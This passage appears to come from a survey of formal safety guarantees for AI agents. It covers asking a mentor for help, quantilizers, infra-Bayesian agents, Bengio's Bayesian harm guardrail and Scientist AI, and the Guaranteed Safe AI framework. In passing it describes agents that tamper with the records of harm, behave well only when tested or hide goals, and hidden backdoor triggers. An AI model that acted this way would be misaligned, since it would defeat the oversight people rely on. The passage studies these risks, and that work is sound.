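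This reply works only if the AI's explanations are honest and the advisor can tell a good one from a bad one. An advisor who approves a plausible but wrong explanation will take a dangerous action, and the first condition of the theorem fails. The 2019 proof also doesn't cover the diary, which Kosoy said needed a formal analysis. Other gaps she named are that the advisor has to be ready to act at any moment, and that an action must have exactly the same effects whoever takes it, although in reality the advisor will at least remember having acted.

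For a risk estimate, Taylor's objection matters more than the size of the constant. Researchers can test how an advisor behaves in ordinary situations, but the theorem assumes the advisor is sane in every state the agent can reach, and a capable system may reach states that no one has seen.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's theorem covers finitely many states, but a real agent hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) address this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They score an agent only on its chance of getting through all rounds without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances in the individual rounds. The total risk therefore has to become small, not just the average risk per round. They show that, in general, any algorithm either asks its human mentor constantly or is almost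 certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, both the regret and the rate of asking tend to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward. The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. Before it acts on a prediction, it checks whether it has seen the mentor take the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If it hasn't, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also occasionally asks at random, which gives the learning algorithm data.

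The proof assumes that an action that is right in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure of similarity based on size alone would mislead the agent. They argue that a better measure would count the two spots as different, but somebody has to supply it.

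The regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, but sometimes only slightly. If n numbers describe a situation, both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 1, halving the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks a question takes 16 times as many rounds. With n = 10, it takes about four million times as many, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers. According to the paper, the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

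It also needs to measure similarity perfectly, and experiments suggest that current methods are far from doing so. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and carried on to the wall. They then let the agent hand over to a mentor, but several established methods of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random at the start of each level. Even the best methods, which were simple, had only moderate success. CoinRun is just one game, and moving the coin is a subtle change, but it was enough to make the agent fail at its task.

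Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that cannot ask for help. In each round it can follow a policy it learned earlier or abstain, which always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows how far each situation is from those it trained on, and its reward changes gradually with that distance. If very distant situations are common enough, any algorithm that always follows the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very distant, no algorithm does well, because the agent can find out whether the policy is safe only by following it.

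Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut prove a bound for an agent that acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows harm. The region grows with the planned number of rounds, so the largest loss from a single mistake can grow too, even though the average loss tends to zero. The agent must also be able to do nothing safely. A chatbot usually meets this condition because it can decline to answer, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't safely stop.

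### Staying close to what people do

Delegative reinforcement learning requires an advisor who never enters a trap, but real people occasionally do. In earlier work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, Taylor proposed a method that starts from this small error rate. Her example, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. If it searches for the single most profitable plan, it may well find one that causes a crash.

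A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take, and ranks them by how well they appear to serve the goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of looking for the best plan. If q is 0.01, it samples from the top 1%.

This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected value of any cost that is never negative is at most 1/q times what it was. The proof does not depend on a description of the cost, so the guarantee covers harms that nobody thought of. Steven Byrnes gives a similar example, in which an AI picks from five plans a person might have made and so multiplies her risk by at most five.

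Suppose one action in a million in the trusted distribution is catastrophic, and q is 0.01. In the worst case, all the catastrophic actions look attractive enough to rank in the top 1%, from which the quantilizer samples. They then make up one in 10,000 of those actions, so the chance of catastrophe is at most 10⁻⁴ per action. Over 10,000 actions the summed bound is 10,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 1, which is vacuous. A person taking 10,000 actions from the trusted distribution would have at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Summing overstates the quantilizer's risk somewhat, but if it failed at the maximum rate, independently each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be about 63%. To bring the summed bound down to one in 1,000 with the same q, the trusted distribution would have to contain at most one catastrophic action in a billion, and hardly any human activity has a record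 long enough to establish that.

The designer could instead apply the method once to a whole plan of 10,000 actions. If at most 1% of people's complete plans end in catastrophe, sampling from the top tenth of those plans gives at most a 10% chance of catastrophe. But the agent is then not much more capable than a person who drafts ten plans and keeps a good one.

Letting the agent choose again at every step gives it more power, but the one-in-a-million rate must then hold in every situation its earlier choices create. Records of people working in normal conditions can't establish this, so Taylor's doubt about Kosoy's advisor also applies to her own method.

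The bound also requires that harm is never negative, so benefits can't be subtracted from it. Suppose one plan in a million does a million units of harm, another does a million units of good and the rest do neither. The average net harm is zero, so a bound of 100 times that average would also be zero. But if the harmful plan is in the top 1% and the beneficial one isn't, the quantilizer's expected net harm is 100 units.

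### When the true world is missing from the hypotheses

Bayes' rule can only move probability among hypotheses the agent already has. If none of them is true, the agent may never notice. Suppose a competitor of the delivery company can predict which road the van will take and blocks it every morning. The van's agent still has only hypotheses N and S, under which one road is clear on 80% of mornings and the other on 50%. It starts undecided and tries the north road. The road is blocked, so the agent comes to favour the south road. When that is blocked too, its beliefs return to even odds. The cycle repeats forever, and the agent always expects at least a 65% chance of a clear road even though every road it chooses is blocked.

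Adding hypotheses doesn't restore realizability, because the world contains other agents as complex as this one. In 2018 Kosoy proposed hypotheses that leave part of the world undescribed, an idea that grew into infra-Bayesianism. In this theory a hypothesis is a set of possible environments, and the agent values a policy by its expected utility in the worst environment in the set. Regret is the best value any policy could guarantee minus the value the agent achieves.

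Suppose there is also a tunnel, which is clear on at least 40% of mornings whatever the competitor does. The first agent would never use it, since 40% looks worse than 65%. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis "the tunnel is clear at least 40% of the time, and anything may happen elsewhere". It may try the north road first if another of its hypotheses predicts better results there, but after enough blocked mornings it will settle for the tunnel. The true environment now only has to belong to one of the sets, so nobody needs to have modelled the competitor. A finite set of hypotheses can also describe an infinite world, by grouping similar states together and assuming the worst about which of them the agent is in.

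A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true, but it guarantees less. If the set includes environments in which every policy fails, the guaranteed value is zero, so any behaviour satisfies the bound. Traps also remain possible: for a hypothesis that contains both two-button worlds, the best guaranteed value is 1/2, which the agent gets by tossing a coin. Its regret is zero by this standard, but it still has a 50% chance of permanent loss.

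*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies how many mistakes a learner makes while learning such incomplete hypotheses, in a simpler setting where it makes predictions but takes no actions. In one example, the learner predicts a car's motion. Physics limits where the car can be a moment from now, but the true hypothesis makes no assumptions about the driver, so it allows a set of positions. The learner also predicts a set. It makes an overconfidence mistake if the car ends up outside the predicted set, and an underconfidence mistake if the set includes a position that the true hypothesis rules out.

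Kosoy proves that every class of hypotheses falls into one of three groups. Over n predictions, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as the square root of n, or grows in proportion to n. In the second group, a million predictions might lead to roughly 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A finite class always has a fixed limit, but that limit can be much higher than in the ordinary theory. With 1,000 hypotheses, the best learner makes at most about ten mistakes if each hypothesis allows only one outcome, but may make as many as 999 if they allow several.

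The theorem still assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, and Kosoy sets aside the case where none is. She points to related work on agents that act, which uses sets of probability distributions and measures regret against the best reward the true hypothesis guarantees. A limit of 999 mistakes also doesn't restrict when they happen or how much harm each one does, so it doesn't give the probability of a disaster.

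## Reading a bound on the probability of harm

A bound on regret or on the number of mistakes limits the chance of a disaster only indirectly. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound that chance directly. In their design, the agent proposes an action, and a separate system, called a guardrail, estimates the probability that the action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a chosen threshold.

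Yoshua Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* proposes a guardrail because tests before release cover only some situations. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but a passed test may only mean that the testers missed the dangerous case, or that the system recognised the test and behaved well during it. A guardrail judges each action as it comes up, so nobody has to foresee every situation.

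Several theories of the world may fit the same data but disagree about what is harmful. In a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio describes a robot in front of two doors. Under one theory, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the other, it gets cake on the left and nothing on the right. If the theories are equally likely and the robot picks one at random to believe, it has a 25% chance of killing people. If it considers both theories, it goes right, because no one dies there under either.

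With more theories the choice is less obvious, so the guardrail needs a rule for combining them. Here is an invented example with three theories about one proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The products add up to 0.0077, which is the average probability of harm. If the threshold is 1%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. A more cautious guardrail uses the highest probability of harm among theories with a posterior above 5%, which is 0.02, and blocks the action. The most cautious guardrail uses the highest probability under any theory, 0.5, and also blocks it.

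The average is the right estimate if we can trust the posterior. But only one theory is true. If it is B, the probability of harm is twice the threshold, and if it is C, the probability is 50 times the threshold. Bengio and his co-authors therefore look for a number at least as high as the probability of harm under the true theory, whichever that is.

### When the observations are independent

Let D be the data so far, x the situation together with the proposed action, and H = 1 the event that harm occurs. T is the true theory, and P(T | D) is its posterior probability. The cautious theory K is the one with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. In the table, K is theory C.

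The first result assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, that the theories make different predictions about them, and that T has a prior above zero. The posterior of T then tends to 1, and after some number of observations, N,

P(H = 1 | x, T, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, K, D).

Once there is enough data, no theory has a higher posterior than T. K has the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, so its product is at least as large as T's. Since K's posterior is no higher than T's, its probability of harm can't be lower than T's.

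The theorem proves that N exists but doesn't give its value, and the guardrail can't determine from the data whether it has passed N. Bengio and colleagues do give the average rate at which T becomes more probable relative to any one rival, and this rate can be very slow when the harm is rare. Suppose a valve fails twice in a million uses under T and once in a million under a rival theory, and the two theories agree about everything else. Starting from even odds, T takes about eight million observations on average to become 20 times as probable as its rival.

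### When each observation depends on earlier actions

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. Without independence, the posterior may never settle on the true theory. But it is unlikely to fall very far. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(T | D) ≥ δ × P(T) at every moment,

where P(T) is the prior probability of the true theory.

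The delivery van example shows why. Suppose hypothesis N is true and the agent starts with even odds, so that 1 divided by the posterior of N is 2. The agent then tries the north road. With probability 0.8 the road is clear, and 1 divided by the posterior falls to 1.625. With probability 0.2 the road is blocked, and it rises to 3.5. The probability-weighted average is still 2. In general, this quantity is positive and never increases on average, so by Ville's inequality, if it starts at 2, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 40. The posterior of N therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 1/40, which is 5% of its prior.

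More data doesn't always raise a true theory's posterior again after it has fallen. Suppose T has a prior of 10% and its only rival has 90%. The first observation is a warning light, which comes on with probability 5% under T and with certainty under the rival. Every later observation is a coin toss, and both theories give it the same probabilities. If T is true, there is a 5% chance that the light comes on and T's posterior drops to about 0.55%, where it stays forever, just above the guaranteed minimum of 0.5%.

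The guardrail can still protect itself by paying attention to improbable theories. It chooses a number α smaller than δ × P(T) and ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those it keeps, and therefore

P(H = 1 | x, T, D) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) among the kept theories τ,

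at every moment and for every proposed action.

Suppose theories A, B and C started with equal priors of one third. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, α can be 0.016, so the guardrail drops theory C and the bound on the probability of harm is 0.02. For 99%, with the same action and data, α must be below 0.0034, so the guardrail has to keep C and the bound rises to 0.5. The rule that ignores theories below 5% corresponds to an α of 0.05, and the theorem guarantees the resulting bound with a probability of less than 85%.

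A simpler version of the bound, which needs no ranking, divides the largest product in the table by δ × P(T). This gives 0.3 at the 95% level and 1.5 at the 99% level. The second value is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

In practice nobody knows P(T), because nobody knows which theory is true. A designer with a short list of equally probable theories can calculate it, but a guardrail for the real world would need an enormous list, and T might have a prior of one in a million. A 99% guarantee would then require an α below one in 100 million. The guardrail would have to take into account every theory with a posterior at least that high, and some of these would probably imply that almost any action is dangerous. If the list doesn't include the true theory, the guarantee fails.

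### What caution cost in a simulation

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each game lasts at most 25 pulls. The machine has a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and each arm has a visible list of its own. An arm's average payment is the number of places where both lists have a one. Individual payments vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a single payment exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, few enough for the agent to calculate its posterior exactly.

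The researchers set the limit at the average reward they expected from the best arm, about 4. This deliberately makes high rewards dangerous, as they might be for a company whose profits conflict with safety. An arm that averages 4 explodes about half the time. To keep the chance of an explosion below 1%, an arm's average reward must be at least 2.3 below the limit, which leaves only arms that average 0 or 1. Even an agent that knew the hidden list would therefore lose about three quarters of the best arm's reward.

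The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 games for each setting. One used the average over theories, two used the cautious rules from the theorems, and one was given the true theory, which the others lacked. With a strict threshold, the average and the guardrail with the true theory both prevented nearly all explosions. With looser thresholds, the average led to frequent explosions and generally earned less than the guardrail with the true theory. The rule for dependent data rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. In between, it performed much like the average, sometimes with both more explosions and less reward. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions are false in this game, was about as cautious as the other rule with a low α.

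These results show that α matters a great deal, but the theorem gives little help in choosing a useful value. With 1,024 equally likely lists, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and once α is above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The results also don't show that a cautious rule beats the average with acceptable downsides.

In a further 10,000 games without a guardrail, the researchers checked how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. This happened considerably more often than the theorem required. But when α was large, the estimate was usually too low for actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, and the good overall record came from the less dangerous actions.

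### Pessimism without a definition of harm

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a related argument for an agent that needs no definition of harm. The agent selects world models in descending order of posterior probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward among these models. The agent always lets a human mentor act if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, and it may also do so if the mentor seems likely to do much better than its own policy.

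For an event that has never happened, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, the agent's models include a pessimistic copy of the real world. The copy is identical to the real world until the explosion and gives zero reward forever after it. The agent's observations before an explosion can't distinguish the two, so the copy never becomes less probable relative to the true model. If β is close enough to 1, the copy remains among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes the explosion then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

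The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the pessimistic copy. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound at or below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. That raises the copy's weight too, but a copy built around a complicated event will still have much less weight than the true model.

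The same argument covers any event that a program of limited complexity can recognise, harmful or not. If the corresponding copy has as much weight, an agent pessimistic enough never to cause the first explosion is also unlikely to produce the first cure for a disease, and would leave that to the mentor. The theorem does not protect against a second explosion.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help tends to zero. They know of no finite-time performance bound for such general environments. The agent's calculations are feasible only with very simple model classes.

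### What a working guardrail would need

The 2024 theorems treat harm as a yes-or-no variable, H. Developers need not define harm completely, but they must supply data that carry information about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of those data to future work. They also identify a way this can fail. Suppose under one theory H = 1 means harm occurred, and under another it means somebody *recorded* harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so even unlimited data would not favour the first. An agent that could disable the recording would look safe under the second theory. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm. If an attempt succeeds, the false records may quickly reduce the true theory's posterior probability.

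A real guardrail would also have to approximate the posterior, because there are too many theories to list. One standard method moves between theories in small random steps, but can take far too long to get from one group of plausible theories to another. Bengio's group instead trains neural networks to guess where other plausible theories lie. Bengio argues that more computing power will bring such estimates closer to the true posterior, so that safety could improve as AI becomes more powerful. However, the theorems assume the exact posterior and do not bound the network's error.

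Cautious rules are especially sensitive to omissions. If the network misses theory C in the table, the average probability of harm falls from 0.0077 to 0.0027, but the highest falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The agent may also learn to exploit errors. If a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that tries 5,000 independent variants has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one through.

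Even a perfect guardrail allows some risk with every action it permits, and these risks add up, as they do for a quantilizer. In the slot-machine game, a 10% chance of harm on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of an explosion, and a 1% chance still gives 22%. The dependent-data theorem can help control this total because its bound holds for all actions at once. The guardrail could add up its bounds for the actions it has permitted and stop the agent before the sum exceeds a set limit. The probability of any harm over the whole period would then be at most δ plus that limit.

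To keep this total below 1% over 1,000 actions, a designer might set δ at 0.5% and allow 0.0005% per action. Even the lowest probability of harm in the table, from theory A, is 200 times that limit. The definition of harm also has to cover slow damage. If thousands of harmless-looking actions together weaken a dam, no single action causes the collapse, so the definition has to refer to the state of the dam.

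Some false alarms are unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithmic guardrail can block every program with a given kind of dangerous behaviour and allow all the others. This is another form of the argument from Rice's theorem. Bengio and colleagues list limiting a guardrail's overcaution as an open problem. A simple theory that wrongly predicts harm from a harmless action may stay compatible with the data, no matter how much is collected. They suggest using a mentor's demonstrations of safe behaviour, as Cohen and Hutter do.

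### Scientist AI

The guardrail has since become part of a larger programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop it. The proposal addresses a gap in the 2024 theorems, which assume that the guardrail reports its estimates honestly. A neural network trained to imitate people or win their approval might learn to give answers that serve a hidden goal.

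*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design meant to prevent this. The Predictor learns from statements that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it can treat a person's claims as evidence to explain. Its training objective is lowest when its answers match the Bayesian posterior. Training must not reward it for the consequences of its answers, a requirement the paper calls consequence-invariance. For example, developers may not choose between two versions based on which one's answers led to better results in the world.

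The central theorem concerns the chance that training nevertheless produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind a guardrail would make a specified harm too likely:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The researchers group all possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies. These figures are invented, and the paper gives arguments that C and R are small.

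The inequality is close to a definition, so nearly everything depends on the arguments that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of danger, or very large ones, which a Predictor is unlikely to produce by chance. They argue that C should be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences. They accept that training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if some feature that improves the training score happens to correlate with dangerousness. Without a good theory of deep learning, the second argument seems harder to turn into a number.

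The 2026 theorem also leaves out several things a risk estimate needs. It measures danger by the posterior, but does not establish that the data are sufficient for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. It does not cover deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, or ordinary errors caused by too little data or computing power. The 2024 theorems bound harm under the true theory, but only for an exact posterior, so combining them with the 2026 theorem would still not bound the ordinary errors of an imperfect network.

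The design also changes the guardrail's measure of risk to the difference between the log-odds of harm if the system answers and the log-odds if it stays silent. Log-odds are the logarithm of an event's odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. This measure avoids counting harm that would have happened anyway, but it tracks relative increases. Raising the probability of harm from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 to the log-odds, while raising it from 10% to 15% adds only about 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first answer and allow the second, even though the second adds far more risk. A designer who wants to limit the total probability of harm would also need an absolute limit.

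LawZero's July 2026 announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be right for the Predictor, whose training rewards honest estimates. But the claim doesn't extend to the agent behind the guardrail, which lost most of its reward in the slot-machine game when the guardrail was very cautious. The announcement describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

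LawZero plans to use the system first as a guardrail for other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* of November 2026. Bengio said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, TRT World reported in *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero therefore hopes that a small demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the most capable models.

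## Guarantees that hold relative to a model of the world

A Bayesian guardrail has to consider every theory of the world that might be true, and its bounds get weaker as the number of theories grows. Another approach is to agree in advance on a model of the world that people can inspect, and prove that the AI system behaves acceptably in that model. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and 14 colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

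"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, ideally with a proof that others can check.

Under this definition, the specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, which can be as weak as a proof that the system will converge on safe behaviour. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution.

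The framework needs a world model because a proof about software alone covers only what the program outputs for each input, and whether an output hurts somebody depends on what happens next. The system can qualify however developers built it, even if it is a neural network that nobody understands, provided the verifier can establish that its behavior is safe.

### Levels of assurance

The paper grades the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by how feasible they are.

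| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Learned models of cause and effect, which people test against scientific models (2) or experts fully audit (3) | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical law (4), or a specification that holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | None, a panel of human judges, or plain language that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for narrow properties (3), logic that relies on learned concepts (4), or AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Hand-written rules for broad safety properties (6), or everything people want in every context (7) |
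| Verifier (0–10) | None, or tests of increasing variety (1–3) | Automated searches for failures (4–5), or searches that would eventually cover every case (6–7) | A search with a known rate of progress (8), a proven limit on the probability of failure (9), or such a limit with a proof short enough to read (10) |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Tests at the lower levels can produce a failure rate, but only for the cases somebody tried. At levels 6 and 7, the answer would be right after unlimited computing time, but nobody knows how wrong it is when the computation stops early. At level 8, we know how much of the space of possible situations remains unexplored. This is not a probability of failure, because an attacker may look for the unexplored part. Only levels 9 and 10 give a direct upper limit on the probability of failure. Level 9 is enough for most purposes, since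 a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that is too long for anyone to read.

The level of the world model determines how far to trust the resulting number. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator gives a limit that is valid for the simulator but may be worthless for the real world.

### A controller for the electricity grid

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to put the framework into practice. The programme's founding plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), listed grid balancing among the areas suitable for an early demonstration. Millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries are expected to be connected to Great Britain's grid over the next decade. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, a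 central computer can't feasibly schedule them all. Learned controllers might be able to, but grid operators haven't adopted them because these controllers lack safety guarantees.

In a much simplified example with invented figures, a neural network controller adjusts thousands of home batteries every ten seconds to keep the grid's frequency near 50 Hz. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand.

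In the world model, each step changes the frequency by the batteries' correction plus a disturbance. Disturbances of up to 0.1 Hz in either direction can occur in any pattern. A larger one, such as from the sudden loss of several power stations, has a probability of at most one in a billion per step. The specification requires at most a 1% chance that the frequency leaves the band from 49.8 to 50.2 Hz during a year.

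The verifier then only has to prove that, from any frequency in the band, the network's correction brings the grid to within 0.1 Hz of 50 Hz. A disturbance of up to 0.1 Hz leaves the frequency inside the band, where the same argument applies to the next step, so only a larger disturbance can take it outside. A year has 3,153,600 steps, so the chance of a larger disturbance in that time is at most 0.32%, and the controller passes.

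The certificate would therefore state that, in this world model, a frequency that starts the year inside the band has at most a 0.32% probability of leaving it during the year. Dalrymple's plan describes guarantees of the same general form, in which a condition at one time limits the probability of a later outcome.

The proof has to cover every frequency in the band. Testing the network at every thousandth of a hertz could still miss a fault between two test points. A verifier can instead calculate bounds on the network's output for a whole range of inputs at once.

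Describing the state of a real grid takes thousands of numbers, so a direct proof may be infeasible. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Nora Ammann proposes "neural certificates" for such cases. A second neural network learns a mathematical function whose existence implies that the grid stays stable. Finding the function is hard, but checking it is much easier, so people have to trust only the checker.

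The system could fail in several ways that would leave this certificate formally correct. A faulty software update might stop the batteries from responding to instructions, a possibility the world model leaves out. The deployed network might round numbers differently from the version the verifier examined because it runs on a different chip. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

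The specification may also omit what people care about most. If the controller could switch off heat pumps as well, it could keep the frequency inside its band on a freezing night by leaving a whole district without heating, and people might die. Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability that the controller injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This would cover the cold district, but a controller that did nothing during a blackout would also satisfy it, so the designers would still have to specify how well the controller must perform.

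### The case against relying on tests

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that testing a controller without modelling the world can't justify high confidence in it, because testers may miss the dangerous case. Bengio gave the same reason for wanting a guardrail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also make a trigger for bad behaviour cryptographically hard to detect. Dalrymple adds that users run models inside larger programs that call them repeatedly, so the conditions a model may face multiply far faster than testers can cover them.

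Tests can still provide a numerical estimate of the failure rate. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and concludes that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This slightly overstates the evidence, since a car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing the test. The estimate may also stop being valid if road conditions change, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

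The paper cites bridges as a historical parallel. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory. The parallel supports using models more than it supports insisting on proofs, because bridge engineers work with approximate models, add safety margins and inspect the result.

Unlike a proof, a trial on a real grid also includes everything the modellers forgot, such as the faulty software update. Chip designers commonly use both methods, proving properties of small components and running randomised tests on the whole chip. The paper accepts that a case for safety can combine theoretical and empirical arguments. Its argument against tests is strongest for failures that are rare, that an adversary is looking for, or that appear only after conditions have changed.

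### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson argued against the approach in detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Formal verification derives guarantees from completely specified rules and symbols. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules, and that the real world seldom fits a simple symbolic description.

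Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. If a small measurement error doubles every day, it is about a thousand times as large after ten days, and a proof based on that measurement may not describe what happens. Measuring more precisely helps only a little, because halving the initial error delays the problem by just one day.

Proofs about harm to people face both difficulties, and "harm" has no agreed definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. They could also pick a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable system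 that optimises for the substitute may find cases where it differs from real harm, as the grid controller did with its frequency band.

Biology may be the hardest field to model. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said one group of proposals would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a system that verifies whether a DNA sequence could help somebody make a pathogen, which requires a model of how molecular structure leads to disease. A machine that provably refuses to make any sequence on a fixed list would be much easier to build, but it would offer much less protection because a dangerous sequence might not be on the list.

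One reply from defenders of the framework is that a world model can be cautious without being accurate. It can allow for a wide range of human behavior, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe across that whole range. The grid example treats disturbances this way, so its proof needs no forecast of when people will boil their kettles. But caution makes safety harder to prove. If the model allowed ordinary disturbances of 0.15 Hz, the network would have to bring the frequency within 0.05 Hz of its target at every step. If the model allowed disturbances of more than 0.2 Hz, even a perfect controller would fail.

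The guarantee can also account for errors in the model. The paper supposes that the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps. If the proof is sound, the real system then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid specification that must hold for a year, with a step every ten seconds, an ε of one in a million guarantees only a 4.3% chance of success, even if the proof leaves no chance of failure within the model. That ε corresponds to an error about every 116 days. To guarantee 99%, the model must be wrong no more than about once a century. The formula is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a failure of the system. It also doesn't show how to obtain a trustworthy value of ε.

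Developers can also narrow the domain. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for applied projects, sought problems that scientists already understand and can measure, and whose outcomes aren't too sensitive to starting conditions. Those criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they exclude most of the situations Dickson had in mind. By adopting them, ARIA concedes much of his argument, because the people most worried about advanced AI expect it to act in politics, biology and the wider economy.

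Dalrymple's plan includes a monitor that compares incoming data with the world model, and a backup controller that performs less well but stays safe in a wider range of situations. This works when there is time to switch to the backup. If the batteries gradually lost capacity, the monitor might give months of warning. A sudden disturbance of 0.4 Hz would push the frequency out of the band within one step, before the backup could act.

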